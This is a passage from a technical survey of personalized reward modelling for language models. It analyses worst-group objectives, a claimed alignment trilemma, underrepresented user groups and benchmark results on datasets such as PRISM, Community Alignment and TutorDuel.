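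The worst-group loss can also come from a group that training can't help. Suppose group 1 is indifferent between all responses, while group 2 has reward gaps of 3 and so chooses its preferred response 95% of the time. Group 1's loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69. If the model gives group 2's preferred responses a probability of 60%, group 2's loss is 0.53, and better training could reduce it to 0.19. That improvement wouldn't change the worst-group loss, because group 1's loss is larger.

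*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) produced this failure in an experiment with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. With 20% of the labels in one of the large groups flipped, worst-group training put all its weight on that group and none on the small one. Worst-group training can still help despite noise. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the groups were sets of maths problems, the weights became concentrated on about 12 groups, but worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 37.7%. A corrected version that kept weight on about 24 groups reached 39.6%.

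Which group is worst off depends on how users are grouped. For example, among four equal groups of users, young city dwellers and old villagers might lose nothing while young villagers and old city dwellers lose 0.4. Grouping these users by either age or place gives every group an average loss of 0.2, which hides the losses of 0.4. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee covers overlapping groups, but only those that developers name in advance. Naming every combination of characteristics doesn't solve the problem because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, finer groups can have far fewer respondents. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations with an average of 0.1% of users each, and the bound above guarantees nothing for groups of that size.

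The majority can also lose a lot under a worst-group objective, which would take 0.5 from each of 99% of users to give the remaining 1% a gain of 0.01, as long as that 1% stayed worst off. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and offer a version that mixes it with average loss. Choosing the mixing weight is a value judgement, as is choosing the welfare function.

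### The trilemma argument

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a much more pessimistic claim. They argue that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, resist disturbances and remain affordable all at once, and call this the alignment trilemma. (*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the same name for a different set of three goals, as a checklist and not an impossibility result.) Their definitions are:

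- A policy is ε-representative if the learned estimate of its value is within ε of its average value to the population.
- It is δ-robust if its average value stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when a random disturbance occurs, such as corrupted data or a change in users.
- A procedure is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow polynomially.

The paper states that achieving both ε < 0.01 and δ < 0.001 for a global population requires on the order of 2^D operations, where D is the number of context dimensions. At D = 50, that is about 10^15 operations. The paper sketches the argument for this bound but does not prove it in full, and it acknowledges that its worst-case reasoning may overstate the number of operations needed in particular settings.

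The definition of representativeness is too weak to support the conclusion. It requires only an accurate estimate of an average, so a policy that gives a minority nothing can satisfy it perfectly. The average isn't hard to estimate either. If one could observe each person's value for a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population or of D. In practice developers observe anonymous comparisons, which may not contain enough information to determine the average, and even exponential computation couldn't supply what is missing.

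Robustness as defined can also be checked with few samples. If a policy survives 3,000 random disturbances, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand. The difficulty arises when the paper replaces random disturbances with the worst possible one. This part of the argument holds, since finding the worst case can be intractable when the class of disturbances is unrestricted.

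The factor 2^D applies to a learner that must treat every combination of characteristics as a separate problem. Shared structure makes this unnecessary, because what the system learns from one user also applies to others who share some of the same characteristics. With 50 recorded characteristics, 4,096 response features and r = 5, Lee and colleagues' model has about 20,700 numbers to learn, or about 26,900 if every pair of characteristics is added. If contexts describe people, covering all 2^50 combinations would also be pointless, because there are about 140,000 times as many combinations as people alive.

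This works only if people's preferences actually have the assumed structure. A preference that appears only in people with one particular combination of five characteristics lies outside both models, so their bounds don't apply to it. Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend structured representations, a smaller set of core values and a narrower class of threats. Their argument is a good reason not to promise to serve arbitrary preferences under arbitrary disturbances, but it doesn't show that representing a diverse population takes super-polynomial resources.

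### People who supply no comparisons

Every bound so far covers either the users in the data or the population they came from, so someone outside both has no guarantee. The data can't show which of two opposite preferences an absent group has, just as they can't for a response that no comparison covers. In Harding and colleagues' formula, the effective sample size is zero if any group has q_g above zero and p_g equal to zero, so they have to assume that every group appears in at least one source.

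Random recruitment limits how large an absent group is likely to be. If none of 1,500 randomly chosen raters belongs to a type, developers can be 95% confident that the type makes up less than 0.2% of the population. In a service with 100 million users, that could still be 200,000 people. Without random recruitment there is no such limit, because people who don't speak the language of the study or never take paid surveys stay absent no matter how many raters the developers add.

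Worst-group training doesn't protect people who are missing from the dataset. It can only give more weight to groups that are in the dataset, and *TPO* (2026) points out that it holds the distribution within each group fixed. The people who answered therefore represent everyone with the same group label. If a country's only respondents are urban graduates, giving that country more weight gives more weight to the preferences of urban graduates.

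The alternative is to infer absent people's preferences from a description of them. Ding and colleagues tested their trained models on simulated people whose labels had never been available. With human labels for a fifth of the training comparisons, the models achieved roughly 75% to 86% of the average improvement from labelling all of them. But the simulated people came from the same artificial collections as the training set, and the model received a written profile of each. The result therefore supports extending a model only to new members of a population it has sampled.

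Using AI predictions in place of missing answers can also hide the problem. Ding and colleagues' method estimates the error in the labels predicted for a person by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. If all four give 95% probability to a response that the person would never choose, the estimated squared error is about 0.05, while the true error is 0.90. The algorithm then treats this person as well served and allocates its human labels to someone else.

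## Tests on language models and human preference data

The bounds concern errors in reward and losses in value, which nobody can observe directly in a real person. Most experiments instead measure accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which the model gives a higher reward to the response the user chose. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Users' choices are noisy, so even a model that knew the true rewards would be less than 100% accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the true rewards predict only 73% of choices between responses whose rewards differ by 1.

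### Real and simulated users

| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Comparisons per user in the tests below |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries, on value-laden topics | About 9 for fitting and 9 for testing |
| Community Alignment | About 15,000 people in five countries | Median of 225 among 200 selected people |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 people comparing summaries of posts | 100 or 150 for fitting; 50 for new users |
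| Chatbot Arena | 38 frequent users of a chatbot comparison site | 25; 12 for new users |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 45; 9 for new users |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated users, built on human ratings of five qualities | 50; 10 to 50 for new users |
| TutorDuel | Simulated students | 24 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the highest- and lowest-scored response from each PRISM exchange. This leaves about 18 comparisons per person, well below the 53 assumed in the earlier calculations. For Community Alignment, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 people with at least 50 English-language comparisons each.

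A simulated user in PersonalLLM is a list of weights on ten existing reward models. In the version that Lee, Kweon and colleagues use, the user picks whichever of eight responses has the highest weighted score and rejects the one with the lowest. These users fit the shared-representation model exactly, with r no larger than 10, and their choices contain no noise. In the setting with the most diverse users, about 96% of them put more than 99% of their weight on a single reward model, so the population is close to ten discrete types. Simulated HelpSteer2 users have the same structure, with weights on five qualities instead. Results on such users can show that a method works when the theory's assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for people.

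### Personal models against a pooled one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits a low-rank model to all users' comparisons. Each user's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and for a new user the method fits only those weights. The published accuracies were too high. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the list's brackets were enough to identify the preferred response. With both responses in the same format, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that this error explained the discrepancy.

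*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a large advantage for another low-rank method, PReF. With fewer than ten answers per user, its AUC (a measure of how well predicted preferences separate the two outcomes) was 10–15% higher than a pooled model's on PRISM and on a second dataset. Separate models for each user did poorly on both. However, Lee, Kweon and colleagues found that PReF performed poorly for new users. On the most diverse PersonalLLM population, it scored 94.4% for users it had trained on, compared with 90.3% for a pooled model. For new users, PReF scored 81.1% and the pooled model 90.5%.

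Three papers from 2026 compare new methods with LoRe and with the prototype method that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *PAL*:

- Variational reward factorisation, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, estimates a probability distribution over each user's preferences and gives uncertain reward estimates less influence in training.
- Meta reward modelling, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learns starting weights that adapt well to a new user in a single update. It also gives more weight in training to users it predicts badly.
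- PerSPL, by Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, also uses responses that nobody has compared. It guesses which of them each user would like or dislike, keeps the confident guesses and trains on those too.

The next table shows the percent accuracy for new users, all of whom are real people. The Reddit rows use 150 training comparisons from each existing user.

| Data and study | Pooled | LoRe | PAL | The study's own method |
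|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
| PRISM, Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Reddit, Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| Reddit, Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| Reddit, Xu and colleagues | 65.2 | 67.7 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 78.1 | 78.4 | 58.4 | 81.0 |

These figures for meta reward modelling come from the version built on the same pretrained reward model as most of its competitors. A version built on a newer reward model scored 65.2% and 69.8%, but part of that gain may come from the newer model being better to begin with.

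In two studies on PRISM, the best personalized methods beat the pooled model by 0.7 and 1.4 points, and LoRe scored below it in both. The pooled models' scores differ by 4 points between the studies, but the studies use different pretrained models and comparisons.

Xu and colleagues report the largest gains, but their pooled model is a weak baseline. On the Reddit data it scored three points lower than the pooled model of Cai and colleagues, and on HelpSteer2 it did worse than the pretrained reward model without further training (63.2% against 67.4%). Their comparison with LoRe is also hard to interpret, because most of PerSPL's lead comes from training details other than the extra responses. The two reward models have the same form and use the same features, but PerSPL's reached 69.6% on the Reddit data, against 67.7% for LoRe, even when Xu and colleagues trained it only on labelled comparisons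 with the standard loss.

Larger general-purpose models are not reliably better at personal judgements. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version on all three of the benchmark's scores.

Personal models do better on simulated users. For new PersonalLLM users, variational reward factorisation beat the pooled model by 4.6 points in the most diverse population (95.1% against 90.5%) and by 1.8 points in the least diverse. This fits the theory's prediction that personalisation helps more when users disagree more. But LoRe and PAL scored below the pooled model in the most diverse population, even though the users satisfied the assumption of a shared representation. Poor results on PRISM therefore need not mean that the assumption is false for people.

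### What a handful of comparisons reveals

The theory predicts only small gains with as little data as PRISM provides. In the earlier example of two known, equally common types that disagree on 20% of pairs, with a reward gap of 1, nine comparisons per user identify the right type for 72% of users and raise accuracy by about 2 points over a pooled model. Fifty comparisons identify it for 93% and raise accuracy by about 4 points. Perfect knowledge of everyone's type would add 4.6 points. Gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points on PRISM are therefore compatible with either substantial or very little disagreement between users.

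Community Alignment provides a stronger test because each person supplies more data. Eldagla and colleagues model each user's weights as a part shared by everyone plus a personal deviation, and fit both together. Setting every deviation to zero after fitting changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Personal weights also didn't improve accuracy among people with at least 200 comparisons, or when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps deviations small.

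They then fitted the population part to 140 people and adapted it to 60 others:

| Comparisons from each new user | Population part only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The personal deviation mostly fitted noise with 5 or 10 comparisons. It still did not help with 50, although that many would have raised accuracy by about 4 points in the two-type example.

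To check that their method could detect real differences between users, Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's response features so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, personal models predicted 88% of choices and a single model predicted 57%. In another check, with artificial personas who often wanted opposite responses, personal models scored 91% and a single model scored 52%. The method can therefore detect strong differences in a dataset the size of PRISM, but the researchers acknowledge that it could miss differences that are weaker or that the features encode differently. Keeping only English-language comparisons may also have removed some of the disagreement in Community Alignment.

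Other studies find gains from more comparisons, but some are small. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per new HelpSteer2 user from 10 to 50, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.0%. Cai and colleagues found that every method they tested improved steadily with more examples, though LoRe needed more of them to improve noticeably. On PRISM, Lee, Kweon and colleagues' method had its largest lead over PAL, 1.9 points, with just one comparison from each new user. One comparison gives little information about a person, so this lead probably comes from a better initial guess for all users.

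Small test sets also make it hard to tell which users a personal model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 38%, which is below chance, for the lowest-scoring tenth of PRISM users. But if every user had a true accuracy of 65% and nine test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average 37% from sampling noise alone. With 15 test comparisons, the median in Eldagla and colleagues' data, they would average 43%. Giving more weight to badly predicted users raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is within the variation between runs. Reddit users have nearly 1,900 test comparisons each, so a low score for one of them is much better evidence that the model predicts that user badly.

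### How many shared dimensions

The experiments seem at first to support a small r. Cai and colleagues gained slightly by going from one shared reward function to two, and saw no noticeable gain from adding more. Lee, Kweon and colleagues got their best results with eight reward functions on PersonalLLM and Reddit, and with twelve on PRISM. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found about the same accuracy with any number from one to twenty.

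These results do not show that people's differences lie in a few dimensions, because if personal weights add almost nothing to accuracy, the number of dimensions hardly affects accuracy either. A better test would compare a low-rank model with a less restricted personal model, using people who have supplied enough data to fit both. The Reddit annotators come closest, with about 3,750 comparisons each, but the experiments above trained on at most 150 comparisons per annotator.

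The number of reward functions a method needs also depends on which weights it allows. With one shared reward function and non-negative weights, LoRe cannot represent two users with opposite preferences, and it scored 51% on the artificial personas. Allowing negative weights raised the score to 89%, the same score LoRe reached with two reward functions.

### Whether higher accuracy means better responses

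Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) find in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that accuracy fails as a criterion for choosing reward models for personalised alignment. This is a serious problem for the comparisons above, nearly all of which rank methods by accuracy.

A more accurate reward model can produce a policy with higher suboptimality. Suppose response A is worth 1 to a user, and B, C and D are worth 0.02, 0.01 and 0. One reward model ranks them A, D, C, B. It gets only three of the six pairs right, but a policy that gives the top-ranked response has suboptimality 0. Another model ranks them B, A, C, D. It gets five of the six pairs right, but its policy has suboptimality 0.98. Accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas suboptimality depends only on which response is ranked first and how far its value falls below that of the best response.

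The responses themselves are harder to evaluate because the people in an existing dataset are not available to judge new ones, as Bose and colleagues point out, so researchers use language models as judges. Lee, Kweon and colleagues generated eight responses to each test prompt from PRISM and had each reward model choose one. A judge model, given the user's profile, then compared each choice with the pooled model's choice. Variational reward factorisation did best, but the test may have favoured it because the eight responses followed styles that it had learned from the data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that PReF's responses beat the initial model's more often than a pooled model's did, by around 10% on PRISM.

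### An online test with simulated students

TutorDuel, a tutoring benchmark by Puech and colleagues, uses a language model to simulate students. The system has answers in six teaching styles, such as rigorous proof or worked examples, and picks two to show the student for each question. To check the simulated students' choices, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The simulated choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

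A method's score is the percentage of excess regret it removes compared with showing random pairs. The benchmark has three groups of 350 arrivals, none of whom the researchers used when designing their method:

| Method | Eight recurring profiles | 350 mixtures of traits | 350 mixtures with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed pair of styles | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Pooled learner that ignores the question | 17 | 32 | 34 |
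| Separate learner for each student (CoLSTIM) | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| Wang and colleagues' clustering | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel without transfer | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best linear policy for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel, the method Puech and colleagues propose, learns from finished sessions how preferences vary and uses that as its starting point for each new student. The version without transfer starts from scratch with each student. Both update after every choice.

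The high scores of the linear policies support the assumption of linear rewards, at least for these simulated students. Such a policy has only seven numbers per student: one for each style, and one for how much weight to give an automatic rating of which style suits the question. But it starts with the best numbers, while a real learner must estimate them from only 24 choices.

Puech and colleagues chose the best fixed pair using a different group of students, so its results understate how well a system can do without personalising. The pooled learner, which learns from the students it serves, removes 17–34% of the excess regret, compared with 5–22% for the fixed pair. Personalisation still has a clear advantage, since CODuel removes 44–48%.

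The benchmark results also support the prediction that earlier users help later ones. CODuel's excess regret was 14–16% below that of the version without transfer among the first quarter of students, and 27–31% below among the last quarter. When the researchers scrambled the style labels separately for each student, so that students no longer shared style preferences, CODuel did about as well as the version without transfer. CODuel relies on the population only when this has predicted earlier students' choices better. In a numerical simulation of users with nothing in common, removing this safeguard raised excess regret to 13% above the level without transfer.

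With eight recurring profiles, Wang and colleagues' clustering algorithm scored 22, below separate learning, although one might expect clustering to work best when profiles recur. With 350 different students, it scored well above separate learning. The algorithm starts with all users linked, and 24 choices may be too few to separate them. In CODuel, a single bell-shaped distribution of preferences worked as well as a mixture of several, so the gain from transfer did not depend on dividing students into types.

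There is less evidence that additional users help when the data come from real people. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a model to each. The first half's model predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own model did (67.0% against 67.2%). This suggests that a few hundred people are enough to learn the population part, but it does not show how many are needed to learn the dimensions along which people differ.

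### Assumptions that remain untested

The data support sharing information within one pool of annotators, but not necessarily between pools. On Community Alignment, the population part improved on the pretrained reward model by 2.9 points for people it had never trained on. But weights fitted to PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model. The two datasets differ in their people, topics and methods of collecting comparisons, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

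None of these datasets meets the condition that the number of comparisons per user, n, be much larger than the number of features, d. With 4,096 features, the looser version of the condition requires about 81,000 comparisons per user, more than 20 times as many as a Reddit annotator supplied. Accuracy after nine or fifty comparisons therefore does not test the per-user theorems that rely on this condition.

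To test how user diversity affects accuracy, researchers would have to vary how much the raters' tastes differ, keep the number of raters and comparisons fixed, and measure accuracy on the same new users each time. The PersonalLLM experiments change the training and test users together. Less diverse users are also easier to predict. The pooled model's accuracy rises from 90.5% to 94.6% when users are less diverse.

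Experiments have tested coverage only indirectly, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. Xu and colleagues varied the source of PerSPL's extra, unlabelled responses on PersonalLLM, after flipping 20% of the labels to make the task harder. The extra responses raised accuracy by 3.2 points when they came from the language models that generated the labelled responses, and by 0.7 points when they came from other models. This result is consistent with unfamiliar responses being less useful, but it does not measure how much a user loses when a policy gives a response unlike any in the data.

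The online benchmark cannot test the predicted growth rates of regret for returning users either, because every student leaves after 24 rounds, even though each group of students provides 8,400 rounds in total.
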